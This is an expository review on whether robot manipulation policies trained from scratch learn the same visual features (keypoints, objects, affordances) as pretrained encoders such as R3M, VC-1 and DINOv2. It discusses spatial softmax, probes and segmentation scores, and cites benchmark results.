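# Do robot policies trained from scratch learn the same visual features as pretrained encoders?

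## Visual encoders in robot policies: trained from scratch or pretrained

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that turns camera images into robot actions. It usually also takes in the robot's joint and gripper readings, called proprioception. The first part of the network, the visual encoder, reduces each image to a list of numbers called features. The rest, the action head, computes an action from those features and any proprioception. Most research on these policies concerns manipulation, in which a robot arm or hand grasps, pushes, inserts or opens things.

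Engineers can train a policy's visual encoder from scratch, also called end-to-end training, by starting with random weights and training the encoder together with the action head on the policy's own robot data. Or they can attach an action head to a pretrained encoder, which has already been trained on other images or video. Both approaches produce working robots. It is less clear whether they produce the same features, and in particular whether both kinds of encoder learn to represent the things a manipulator seems to need: keypoints (the positions of particular points in the scene), whole objects, and affordances (the actions that an object or part of it allows, such as grasping a handle).

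### The policy and its training signal

Ignoring a step that crops and resizes the images, Ku, Winge and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness of Visual Representations for Object Assembly Task Requiring Spatio-Geometrical Reasoning*, write the policy as

$$\hat a = h_\phi\big(g_\theta(I_1),\dots,g_\theta(I_V),\,s\big)$$

where $I_1,\dots,I_V$ are the images from $V$ cameras, $g_\theta$ is the encoder with weights $\theta$, $s$ is the state of the robot, $h_\phi$ is the action head with weights $\phi$, and $\hat a$ is the predicted action. For their two-armed robot an action is 18 numbers, nine for the position and orientation of each gripper. Newer policies keep this division and enlarge the parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, use a "representation extractor" that also takes a written instruction, followed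 by an "action generator" that outputs 12 or 50 actions at a time.

The usual way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning. A person or a scripted controller performs the task a number of times, and each recorded moment gives a pair: the observation $O_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert^2 .$$

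Some policies replace the squared error with a likelihood or with flow matching, which trains the head to turn random noise into an action in small steps. Both still use the demonstrated action as the target.

### What shapes the encoder

When the encoder starts from random weights, the action error is all it has to learn from. Writing $z=g_\theta(I)$ for the features of one image, the chain rule gives

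$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \hat a}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta},$$

so every change to the encoder passes through the action head. If the colour of the table never helps to predict what the demonstrator did, nothing pushes the encoder to record it. If the colour happens to go along with the action in the demonstrations, training will favour it even though it is irrelevant to the task. The loss does not mention objects, parts or points, and the encoder picks them up only so far as they lower the action error. Chen and colleagues note how indirect this signal is, and add a small second loss that trains their policy to identify the current task from its visual features.

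Pretrained encoders learn from quite different errors. R3M, by Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, is a convolutional network trained on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of first-person video of people cooking, assembling things and so on. One part of its loss is time-contrastive. Take three frames $i$, $j$ and $k$ from a video, in that order, and one frame from some other video, with features $z'$. The loss is

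$$\mathcal L_{\text{time}}=-\log\frac{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}+e^{S(z_i,z_k)}+e^{S(z_i,z')}}$$

where $S$ is the negative distance between two feature vectors. It is small when frame $i$ lies closer to $j$ than to the later frame $k$ or to the frame from elsewhere. Features that change steadily as an activity unfolds, such as the gap between a hand and a jar, help to bring it down.

Another part of the loss ties the features to language. An extra network takes the features of the opening frame, those of a later frame and a sentence describing the clip, and scores how much of the described action is completed between the two frames. Training raises the score for later frames and lowers it for sentences that don't match the clip. L1 and L2 penalties on the size of the features push the encoder towards a sparse, compact code. In Nair and colleagues' robot tests, removing the language part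 had the largest effect, lowering average success from 62.4% to 53.2%, while removing the L1 penalty lowered it by three points.

MVP and VC-1 are vision transformers trained to fill in missing parts of images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and computes a feature vector, or patch token, for each. In *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022) trained MVP by hiding 75% of the squares and passing the rest through the encoder. A light decoder, trained along with the encoder, reconstructed the hidden pixels. They used about 700,000 unlabeled images of people handling objects, with no information about the order of the frames. VC-1, from *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* by Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, has the same objective but was trained on 5.6 million images from first-person video and from ImageNet,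 a standard collection of photographs. The reconstruction loss treats the pixels of a mug the same way as those of the wall behind it.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained *DINOv2* by self-distillation rather than pixel reconstruction. Self-distillation uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Each copy receives a different crop of the same image and outputs a probability distribution over learned categories, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher. The loss $-\sum p_t\log p_s$ pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. A second loss of the same form trains the student to match the teacher's output for image patches that are hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the procedure needs no human labels. The training set was 142 million web images, which the team selected for their similarity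 to images in curated collections.

Plain behaviour cloning trains an encoder only to predict robot actions, while none of these pretraining losses includes actions, so there is reason to expect different features. The features could still be similar because all the training images show objects, and an encoder that tracks objects will do fairly well at predicting actions, ordering video frames and restoring hidden patches. The losses alone are not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

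Engineers can freeze a pretrained encoder, so that behaviour cloning changes only the action head's weights $\phi$, or fine-tune it, so that behaviour cloning also changes the encoder's weights $\theta$, starting from their pretrained values. Freezing makes training faster because the features of each training image need to be computed only once. In one set of timings in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a training step took 0.003 seconds with the fastest frozen encoder and 0.263 seconds from scratch. Freezing also helps when comparing features, because a frozen encoder is unaffected by the robot data, whereas a fine-tuned encoder's features reflect both pretraining and the robot data.

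### Four things that "the features converge" can mean

Convergence here means that separately trained encoders develop increasingly similar features. It does not refer to the speed or end of a training run. The term covers at least four claims, which need different tests.

The weakest claim that two encoders learn the same features is that the same quantities can be predicted from both. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small and often linear model, to predict a quantity such as the position of a mug from each encoder's fixed features.

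A stronger claim is that two encoders arrange images similarly, so that images with nearby features in one encoder also have nearby features in the other. Similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, measure this.

Another possible claim is that both encoders respond to the same image regions. The usual evidence is saliency maps, which show the regions that most affect a network's output. Encoders whose maps agree may still extract quite different features from the same region, such as the colour of a handle in one encoder and its angle in the other.

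The final test, exchange, is the most demanding in practice. Researchers replace the encoder in a working policy with the other one, leave the action head unchanged, and see whether the robot still does the task.

Two encoders can represent the same information and still not be interchangeable. Suppose one outputs the horizontal and vertical position of a mug as $(x, y)$, and the other outputs $(y, x)$. A probe can recover the position perfectly from either, the distance between any two images is the same in both, and both depend on the same pixels. But an action head trained on the first encoder and connected to the second will send the gripper to the wrong place almost every time.

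*R3L* (2024), a study of control agents that act from images, reports that agents trained from different random seeds develop distinct features, so one agent's encoder does not work with another's controller. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) describes a transformation between the two parts that makes them compatible. A transformation cannot add information that the encoder lacks, so where this works, the encoder must already have captured what the controller needs, in a form the controller had not learned to use.

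### How success rates raised the question

The early comparisons measured how often robots completed tasks, mostly in simulation, and did not examine features. They used benchmarks such as Adroit (a dexterous hand), MetaWorld (an arm at a table) and DeepMind Control (mainly walking figures and simple arms). Later work often uses three others. *LIBERO*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), has 130 simulated tasks with written instructions, in four suites, and 50 human demonstrations for each task. On LIBERO, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that freezing a DINOv2 encoder lowered their policy's success rate by 19.8 percentage points. Robomimic, from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), provides human demonstrations for five simulated tasks that range from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a wrench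 on it. *RoboTwin 2.0*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), has 50 two-armed tasks for five simulated robots and randomly varies clutter, lighting, backgrounds and table height.

In 2022 the results favoured pretraining. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) tested a range of frozen encoders from computer vision in four domains, and every one beat training from scratch. They had only 25 to 100 demonstrations for each manipulation and locomotion task. They also found that features from early layers suited fine control and features from late layers suited navigation, so the features an encoder provides depend on which layer is used. Nair and colleagues reported that frozen R3M beat training from scratch by more than 20% across 12 tasks, again with few demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues trained their action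 heads by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) and found that, on seven of eight tasks, MVP was clearly better than an encoder trained to label ImageNet photographs.

Hansen and colleagues suspected that the encoders trained from scratch in earlier comparisons had been weak baselines. They trained a small convolutional network of four to six layers and added a standard technique, shifting each training image slightly at random. On Adroit, with 100 demonstrations per task, this raised its success rate from 19.4% to 63.1%. Frozen R3M scored 64.0%, the encoder of Parisi and colleagues 52.9% and MVP 44.0%. On a real arm, the small network picked up an object in 55% of trials, against 35% for the best frozen encoder, but with only 20 trials for each of two seeds, that gap could easily be noise. With only about ten demonstrations, frozen encoders kept a slight lead. The best Adroit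 result, 80.5%, came from R3M fine-tuned with the same random shifts. A good part of the early advantage of pretraining evidently came from comparing it with badly trained networks.

Majumdar and colleagues then widened the comparison to 17 tasks from seven benchmarks and found that no encoder was best on all of them. R3M had the highest score on MetaWorld, 96.0%, but scored only 30.6% at navigating to a place shown in a photograph, where an encoder trained from scratch reached 62.5%. VC-1 had the best average and beat training from scratch on every benchmark, but R3M scored higher on three of the seven. Their encoder trained from scratch was a large vision transformer, which scored 44.0% on Adroit, well below the 63.1% of the small network with random shifts. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but encoders trained from scratch clearly vary widely in quality. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues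 (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five pretrained encoders on physical robots, and again the best one depended on the task.

Ku and colleagues reported the clearest result in the other direction. Their robot had to fit a peg held in one gripper into a matching hole held in the other. The parts came in nine shapes, including an arrow, a key and a pentagon. In the easy variants, the parts were slightly shifted or tilted in the grippers, and the policy succeeded at least 90% of the time with every encoder. In the hard variant, a part could also be turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so the policy had to identify which way the shape faced.

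| Encoder | Small tilt | Quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 1.000 | 0.775 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, frozen | 0.975 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, frozen | 0.925 | 0.425 |
| R3M ResNet-50, frozen | 1.000 | 0.275 |

*Success rates after 100 demonstrations, from Ku and colleagues. ResNets are convolutional networks, here of 18 or 50 layers; CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.*

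With 1,000 demonstrations and sideways shifts added to the turns, only the smaller of the two networks trained from scratch beat frozen CLIP. The smaller network scored 0.825, the larger one 0.425, and CLIP 0.500.

### Why equal success does not show equal features

The perfect scores in the column for small tilts show only that each encoder's features were good enough for that task, not that the features converged. R3M and the ResNet-50 trained from scratch have the same architecture and both score perfectly there, but the frozen R3M encoder, with the same weights, scores 0.275 on quarter turns.

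Majumdar and colleagues report a more extreme case. On their tasks for TriFinger, a three-fingered robot that touches and pushes a cube, a transformer trained from scratch scored 56.1 and the smaller MVP encoder scored 59.7. A frozen transformer with random weights scored 57.8. Random weights still pass on some information about the image, and the policy also receives proprioception, which together were evidently enough to match a trained encoder here. Similar scores therefore don't show that two encoders have similar features, since the same reasoning would imply that training had not changed the encoder's features.

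The action head makes it harder to infer an encoder's features from the robot's behaviour, because it trains on whatever features it receives. It can learn to undo a rotation, a change of scale or a swap of coordinates without any visible effect on behaviour. Different mechanisms can also perform the same function. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesises that even a single network often contains several separate mechanisms for one function, where one shared mechanism would have been enough. If that can happen within one network, matching behaviour is weak evidence that two networks work the same way internally.

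A difference in success rates is also ambiguous. R3M may have scored 0.275 because its features lack the peg's orientation, or because they encode it in a form that a small action head cannot learn to extract from 100 demonstrations. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the features themselves.

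## Keypoints in encoders trained from scratch

Some visuomotor policies use a layer called spatial softmax, which outputs features that are positions in the camera image. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) used it to train a robot's vision and control together, and it remains common in behaviour cloning. A person can draw the positions on the image and see whether they fall on the mug, the gripper or the wall, so these policies are an obvious place to look for keypoints an encoder has learned from actions.

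### From feature map to keypoint

The convolutional layers of an encoder output a stack of feature maps, or channels. Each map is a grid of numbers, and a high number in one cell means that the channel's pattern is strongly present around there. Write $a_{cij}$ for the activation of channel $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Spatial softmax first turns each map into positive weights that add up to 1:

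$$s_{cij}=\frac{e^{a_{cij}/\alpha}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{a_{ci'j'}/\alpha}}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest activation. Levine and colleagues left it out, which amounts to $\alpha=1$. The layer then computes the expected position under these weights,

$$f_{cx}=\sum_{i,j}s_{cij}\,x_{ij},\qquad f_{cy}=\sum_{i,j}s_{cij}\,y_{ij},$$

where $(x_{ij},y_{ij})$ is the image position of the cell. The pair $(f_{cx},f_{cy})$ is the channel's keypoint. In Levine and colleagues' network, 32 maps of 109 by 109 cells, about 380,000 numbers, shrink to 64.

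Take a single row of three cells at positions −1, 0 and 1, with activations 0, 0 and 2.08. At $\alpha=1$ the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the keypoint is

$$0.1\cdot(-1)+0.1\cdot 0+0.8\cdot 1=0.7 .$$

The strongest response is at 1, but the other two cells pull the average towards the middle. Halving the temperature moves the keypoint to about 0.95. Because the weighted average shifts with small changes in the activations, training can use the action error to determine which way to adjust the encoder. Picking the highest cell would give exactly 1, but small changes in the activations would usually leave that output unchanged.

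Suppose the row contains two identical objects, at −1 and 1. Their activations are equal, so they get equal weights and the keypoint lands at 0, where there is no object. Training does not necessarily correct this. *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection* (2025) gives the example of a map with peaks at 0 and 4 when the true position is 2. The average is correct, so the training error is zero even though neither peak is on the target. *Localization with Sampling-Argmax* (2021) reports that networks trained through such an average tend to produce maps with several peaks. Both papers concern networks that learn from labelled positions, but the averaging works the same way in a robot policy.

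Hidden objects cause a related problem. If a channel's pattern is out of view and its map is flat, the average position is the centre of the image, so the output is the same as for a real object at the centre. Levine and colleagues acknowledged that their representation assumes each feature appears exactly once in every image.

### The learned points on the PR2 robot

Levine and colleagues trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to screw the cap on a bottle, hook a toy hammer's claw under a nail, hang a coat hanger on a rack, and push a block through the matching hole of a shape-sorting cube. The position of the bottle, nail, rack or cube varied by 10 to 20 cm in each direction. Simple controllers that knew the object's exact position learned each task first. The network then learned to reproduce their motor torques from camera images and the robot's joint readings. It was therefore trained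 on action error, much as in behaviour cloning, but with a controller in place of the human demonstrator.

After training, the keypoints lay on the target object and on the robot's gripper and arm. They tended to fall on distinctive spots, such as the left pole of the clothes rack and the left corners of the shape-sorting cube. In the bottle task, points lay on both sides of the bottle, including one on the cap.

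The policy started from pretrained weights, although the paper's title could easily suggest otherwise. To save time on the robot, the team first trained the same convolutional layers to predict the target object's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from 1,000 images. The first-layer filters in that pose network came from a model trained to label ImageNet photographs. After transferring the pose network's convolutional layers to the policy, the team trained only the action head for a while, so that large early errors would not wipe out the inherited features, and then trained the whole network together.

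The pretraining helps with the question of convergence because it allows the keypoints to be compared before and after end-to-end training. The finished policy had more points on the target and the robot arm than the pose network did, and fewer on the background. On the bottle, the pose network had found points only along the right edge. The new points also worked better. When the team froze the pose network's convolutional layers and trained only an action head on its keypoints, the robot succeeded in 70.4% of trials with the shape-sorting cube and 55.6% with the bottle, at the positions used in training. End-to-end training raised these figures to 96.3% and 88.9%.

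Two networks with the same architecture, one initialised from the other, ended up with different keypoints even though both had to locate the object. That counts against the idea that any sensible objective leads to the same points. However, the evidence for where the points fell is a set of annotated pictures, without counts or repeated runs, and a second policy trained from another random seed might also have differed from the first. During training the robot usually held the target in its left gripper, so the team covered the left arm with cloth to stop the network from inferring the object's position from the arm's appearance. Without the cloth, some of the points might well have fallen on the arm.

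### Points learned by reconstructing images

*Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (Finn, Tan et al., 2015) trained a similar encoder without any actions in the loss. Spatial softmax reduced each image to 16 keypoints, and a single linear layer reconstructed a small greyscale version of the image from their 32 coordinates. The loss also penalized sudden changes in the keypoints' velocity. Here too, the first-layer filters came from an ImageNet model, while the other layers were trained on about 5,000 frames per task. The objective loosely resembles the pixel reconstruction used to train MVP and VC-1, but at a much smaller scale and on the robot's own images.

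The learned points fell on the objects that moved while the robot was collecting images, and mostly not on the background. Levine and colleagues' points fell in roughly the same places, which is the best sign in this early work that different losses can lead to similar keypoints. This is probably because the decoder can store an unchanging background in its own weights, so the points only have to encode what differs between images. In these recordings, that was chiefly the arm and the things it pushed.

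Lighting and camera exposure also differed between images, and some of the points encoded those differences. Finn and colleagues therefore filtered the points. They counted a point as present only if at least 95% of its softmax weight lay in the few cells around it, a test that would also reject a point at the empty midpoint between two objects. They then discarded every point that was not steadily present in a short recording of the goal. For a task in which the robot scooped up a bag of rice, three of the 16 points survived. In a block-pushing task, the robot finished an average of 0.9 cm from the goal with the filter, while the controller became unstable without it. Describing only the surviving points would make the encoder look more object-centred than it was.

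In *Self-Supervised Correspondence in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake (2019) later trained the same 16-point spatial-softmax encoder with two different losses. They trained one version by reconstruction and then froze it, and trained the other end-to-end on demonstrated actions. In simulation, policies using the reconstruction encoder pushed a plate to its goal in 53.0% of trials, compared with 5.5% for the end-to-end encoder. For pushing a box, the rates were 31.0% and 100%. Policies that received the true image positions of points on the object succeeded in 92.0% of plate trials and 100% of box trials. The paper did not compare the learned keypoints directly, but equivalent keypoints seem unlikely to have produced such a reversal between tasks.

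### How much of this does the layer impose?

A spatial softmax outputs a list of image positions even when the weights below it are random. The policy's features are points because the engineer chose this layer, so only the places where the points settle during training can be evidence of learning.

In *Learning of feature points without additional supervision improves RL from images*, Boney, Ilin and Kannala (2021) trained encoders from scratch by reinforcement learning on simulated walkers, swinging poles and simple arms. They used a variant of spatial softmax that computes the two coordinates separately. Some of the learned maps responded to part of an object, others responded to several objects at once, and one in the pole-balancing task responded to the background. In a walking task, one map had peaks on both the front and the back leg, so its keypoint lay somewhere between them. Here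 the two-object failure is useful, because the midpoint moves whenever either leg does, which may be all the controller needs. Boney and colleagues conclude that learned feature points do not typically correspond to visual cues that a person could explain.

The amount of data also affects where the keypoints settle. *GAP* (Buoso, Protopapa and colleagues, 2026) observed that they stick to particular objects when the policy has 200 or more demonstrations. With very few, they tend to settle on high-contrast but irrelevant details such as the table's texture. The encoders in *GAP* were pretrained and frozen (R3M, DINOv2 and VC-1), and only a small adapter, consisting of two convolutional layers and the spatial softmax, learned from the actions. A network with far more weights to learn from the same few demonstrations would presumably be at least as prone to this, though the experiment doesn't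 test that.

Clutter also causes problems for spatial softmax. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports noisy keypoints in a table-clearing task on a real robot. The spatial-softmax policy completed that task in 35% of trials, compared with 85% for scooping and pouring coffee beans. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), which proposes attention-based pooling for frozen encoders, likewise reports that spatial softmax helps slightly in familiar scenes but struggles in altered ones.

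### One encoder, four kinds of pooling

In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what spatial softmax contributes by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. Their encoder was a ResNet-18 that started from random weights and trained end-to-end with the policy. They compared spatial softmax with average pooling (which keeps the mean of each feature map), max pooling (which keeps its highest value) and no pooling. They tested each version with three kinds of action head on three Robomimic tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg), using three random seeds.

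| Pooling | Numbers passed on | Diffusion | Flow matching | MeanFlow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial softmax | 64 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| Average | 512 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 81.1 |
| Max | 512 | 68.4 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| None | 4,608 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 65.8 | 70.7 |

*Success rates in percent, averaged over the three tasks, from Chen, Hu and colleagues. Like flow matching, diffusion and MeanFlow turn random noise into actions; MeanFlow does so in one step.*

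The version without pooling receives everything that the spatial softmax receives but does worst, so the keypoints' advantage cannot come from extra information. Keypoints put the information in a form that the action head can learn to use from the available demonstrations, and 64 numbers leave less room for overfitting than 4,608. Similarly, in Levine and colleagues' pose network, the average error was 1.30 cm with keypoints and 4.75 cm with an ordinary fully connected layer in their place. Average pooling discards the location of every response but still does surprisingly well, trailing keypoints by less than three points with flow matching. The strength of its channels must carry some information about position, because a policy could hardly pick up a can without any indication of where it is.

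Chen, Hu and colleagues also shuffled the keypoints at random during training and testing, keeping each point's two coordinates together. Average success fell from 90.0% to 33.0%, and success on the can task fell to 2.3%. The action head evidently relies on which channel each point comes from. Nothing in the training fixes the order of the channels, so two encoders could place their points on exactly the same spots and still fail the exchange test.

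The term "keypoint" fits these features less well than it fits Levine and colleagues'. The ResNet-18 reduces each 84-by-84-pixel image to 3-by-3 maps, so every point is an average over nine cells. Wang and colleagues calculate that a cell in the last stage of a ResNet-18 can in principle draw on a region 435 pixels wide, several times the width of the image. A cell on the left can therefore respond to an object on the right, and the policy could use a point's "position" as a general-purpose number that has little to do with where anything is.

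The coarse grid may also explain an exception. On ToolHang, the Robomimic task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, spatial softmax on the final maps had the lowest success rate, 4.7%, compared with 7.3% for average pooling, 8.0% for max pooling and 8.7% for no pooling. These rates are based on very few successes, from seven (4.7%) to 13 (8.7%) in 150 attempts. But taking keypoints from several stages of the network, including earlier ones with finer grids, raised the rate to 11.3%, which fits the idea that the last maps are too coarse for precise work.

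Chen, Hu and colleagues made saliency maps for the predicted actions to see what the encoders had learned. With spatial softmax, the highlighted regions were compact and lay on the object, the gripper and their point of contact. With the other kinds of pooling, they were more diffuse and less consistent. All four encoders started as randomly initialized ResNet-18s and learned from the same demonstrations with the same losses. If the maps accurately reflect what the encoders learned, training from scratch does not produce one characteristic set of features, even when the data are identical.

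The maps are selected pictures without a score, and the layer itself probably accounts for part of the contrast. Most saliency methods use gradients. For spatial softmax, the effect of one cell's activation on the horizontal coordinate is

$$\frac{\partial f_{cx}}{\partial a_{cij}}=\frac{s_{cij}\,(x_{ij}-f_{cx})}{\alpha},$$

which is close to zero wherever the weight $s_{cij}$ is small. For average pooling it is the same constant in every cell. A gradient-based map would therefore look more concentrated with spatial softmax even if the convolutional filters underneath were identical.

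### Comparing keypoints with encoders that have none

R3M, VC-1 and DINOv2 have no spatial softmax, and neither do many encoders trained from scratch. Their features are not image positions, so they can't be plotted on the image and compared. These encoders may still encode keypoints, because a mug's position can be easy to compute from hundreds of numbers even if none of them is a coordinate.

Buoso and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is the case for VC-1. They kept VC-1 frozen and trained the small adapter on simulated images of a robot lifting a cube. The loss used the simulator's outlines of the objects and the gripper, but no actions. It rewarded keypoints that centred on the outlined shapes, spread over their extent and kept apart from one another. In sample images, the keypoints then fell on the objects in a different task, and even in a different simulator, before any further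 training. With 30 demonstrations of the square-nut task, training the adapter this way first raised the policy's success rate from 23% to 37%. Training it first to predict actions on the same scenes gave 19%, so the gain did not come simply from seeing more images.

Two small convolutional layers were enough to extract object positions from VC-1's features, so the features already contained those positions in a fairly accessible form. VC-1 and a spatial-softmax policy with points on its objects therefore converge in the weakest sense, which is that the same quantities can be predicted from both encoders. But the object outlines determined where the adapter's points went, so the result does not show that VC-1 organises images around those points by itself.

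Pretrained weights still help when both kinds of encoder use the same spatial softmax layer, which makes for a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues trained diffusion policies with this layer on 100 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, and starting from ImageNet weights improved the success rate by 40.5% in relative terms. They attribute the benefit to low-level filters, such as edge detectors, in the early layers. The improvement suggests that this amount of data was not enough for the networks trained from scratch to learn equally good filters, although they also produced keypoints.

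## Objects, parts and affordances in both kinds of encoder

Researchers inspect an encoder's attention, compare its patch tokens, or train probes on its features to find out whether an encoder without keypoints represents objects, parts or affordances. They have used all three methods on pretrained encoders but have done much less work on encoders trained only on robot actions. The most useful evidence on the latter comes from one test of patch features and one set of grasping experiments.

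### Object outlines in attention maps

In addition to its patch tokens, a vision transformer usually has a summary token that collects information from the whole image. Each block has several attention heads, and each head gives every patch a weight that sets how much that patch contributes to the summary token. In some encoders, a picture of the last block's weights shows the outline of the main object, although the encoder was never trained on outlines. Researchers call this emergent segmentation.

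To turn the maps into a score, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, averaged the last block's weights over its heads, enlarged the result to the size of the image and converted it into a mask $A$. They compared this with the correct mask $B$ of the object in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The score is the Jaccard index, averaged over the photographs:

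$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the attention mask covers 60 patches, the object covers 80, and the two share 40, together they cover 100 patches and the score is 0.4. The test requires no robot and no further training.

Burns and colleagues then trained behaviour-cloning policies on 15 frozen encoders, including R3M, MVP, DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO. They used ten demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They tested every policy in its original training scene, and again with different lighting, different textures, or one, three or nine extra objects.

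Ten of the 15 encoders were vision transformers. Among these, the segmentation score correlated strongly with average success in the changed scenes, in both rank and linear correlation. Accuracy at labelling ImageNet photographs and preference for shape over texture were both poor predictors. Success in the original scene could also be a poor guide. A small version of MVP fell from 39.86% there to 6.63% in the changed scenes. In one example from Burns and colleagues, extra objects lowered success by 37% for an encoder whose attention segments objects and by 85% for MVP, whose attention doesn't. MVP's attention shifted towards an irrelevant box of sugar.

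The sample had only ten encoders, and they differed in more than segmentation. DINO and MoCo-v3, another self-supervised encoder, also trained on more heavily altered images than the masked-reconstruction models did, and Burns and colleagues think these alterations matter a good deal for robustness. Their check on a real robot compared only MoCo-v3 and MVP. The policies learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a screwdriver, and were then tested under new lighting and with the screwdriver in new positions. The policy that started from MoCo-v3, which has a high segmentation score, succeeded in four of ten trials, and the one that started from MVP in none. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo-v3 policy found it reliably but often gripped it in the wrong place. An encoder can evidently separate an object from its surroundings without making it easy to find the part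 to hold.

In *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison, pretraining the same vision transformer with several losses on several image collections, using 241,000 images each time. On ImageNet photographs, which average 1.7 objects each, DINO and a related method called iBOT gave the best features for manipulation. On COCO, whose everyday scenes average 7.3 objects, both did much worse, and their attention maps outlined objects less well. Across these models, task success correlated with the segmentation score (here taken from the best single attention head) at 0.72.

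This matters for training from scratch because a robot's camera images look more like COCO than ImageNet. They show a table with several things on it, usually from a fixed viewpoint. If DINO's loss doesn't readily produce object outlines from such pictures, the action error may be even less likely to, since it involves no comparison between two views of the same object. Learning about objects from such pictures is still possible, however. Wen and colleagues also designed a loss that groups patches and compares the groups between two views of an image, and it worked well on crowded scenes and first-person video.

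Neither study scored an encoder trained from scratch on robot actions. Many such encoders can't be scored, because the score requires a summary token. ResNets don't have one, so the pretrained encoder R3M can't be scored either, and some policies with vision transformers discard the token and pass on only the patches. The object test with the best record therefore doesn't settle how the two kinds of encoder compare.

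### Predicting the state of the scene

A probe can test for objects in any architecture. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026), the probe predicts the full state of a simulated scene, which the simulator supplies automatically. The state consists of each object's position, orientation, size and material, along with the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the pose of its gripper.

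The probe receives a box $b_i$ around object $i$ in the image. It averages the encoder's features $z_p$ over the places $p$ inside the box and applies one linear layer:

$$u_i=\frac{1}{|b_i|}\sum_{p\in b_i} z_p,\qquad \hat s_i=Wu_i+c .$$

Because the box already gives the object's location, the test measures what the features there encode about the object, not whether the encoder separates the object from the background. Dong and colleagues rescaled the results for each quantity so that the worst encoder got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged over the quantities. Two encoders with different strengths can therefore get the same score, for example if one does better on orientation and the other on material.

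The study tested nine pretrained encoders, including R3M, DINOv2, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and trained a diffusion policy on each with 50 demonstrations per task. It then correlated the policies' success rates with the state score and with a segmentation score.

| Simulated tasks | State prediction | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.691 | −0.268 |
| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.527 |
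| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | −0.475 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.688 | 0.048 |
| Average | 0.753 | −0.042 |

*Correlation (Pearson's r) between each score and policy success across nine frozen encoders, from Dong and colleagues. RoboCasa simulates household kitchens; SimplerEnv imitates two real robot set-ups.*

On average, segmentation had no relation to success. This doesn't necessarily contradict Burns and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues correlated their score with success in altered scenes, and segmentation did fairly well here only in RoboCasa, which is also the only set of tasks with a large difference between training and test scenes. The scores differ too. Dong and colleagues credit theirs to Burns and colleagues, but they also computed it for ResNets, which have no summary token, so it can't be the same measure of the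 summary token's attention. The sample is also small. With nine encoders, an observed correlation of 0.69 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.93. The high state-prediction figures in all four sets of tasks are more convincing together than any one of them would be alone.

Different tasks also depended on different parts of the state. In MetaWorld and RoboCasa, the best single predictor of an encoder's ranking was how well it captured object size. For the Google robot it was how well the encoder captured the gripper's pose, and for the WidowX arm it was how well it captured the objects' orientation. The best encoders changed accordingly, with DINO and DINOv2 doing well in RoboCasa and R3M doing well in SimplerEnv. If the pretrained encoders had all learned the same description of a scene, their ranking should have been more stable across these environments.

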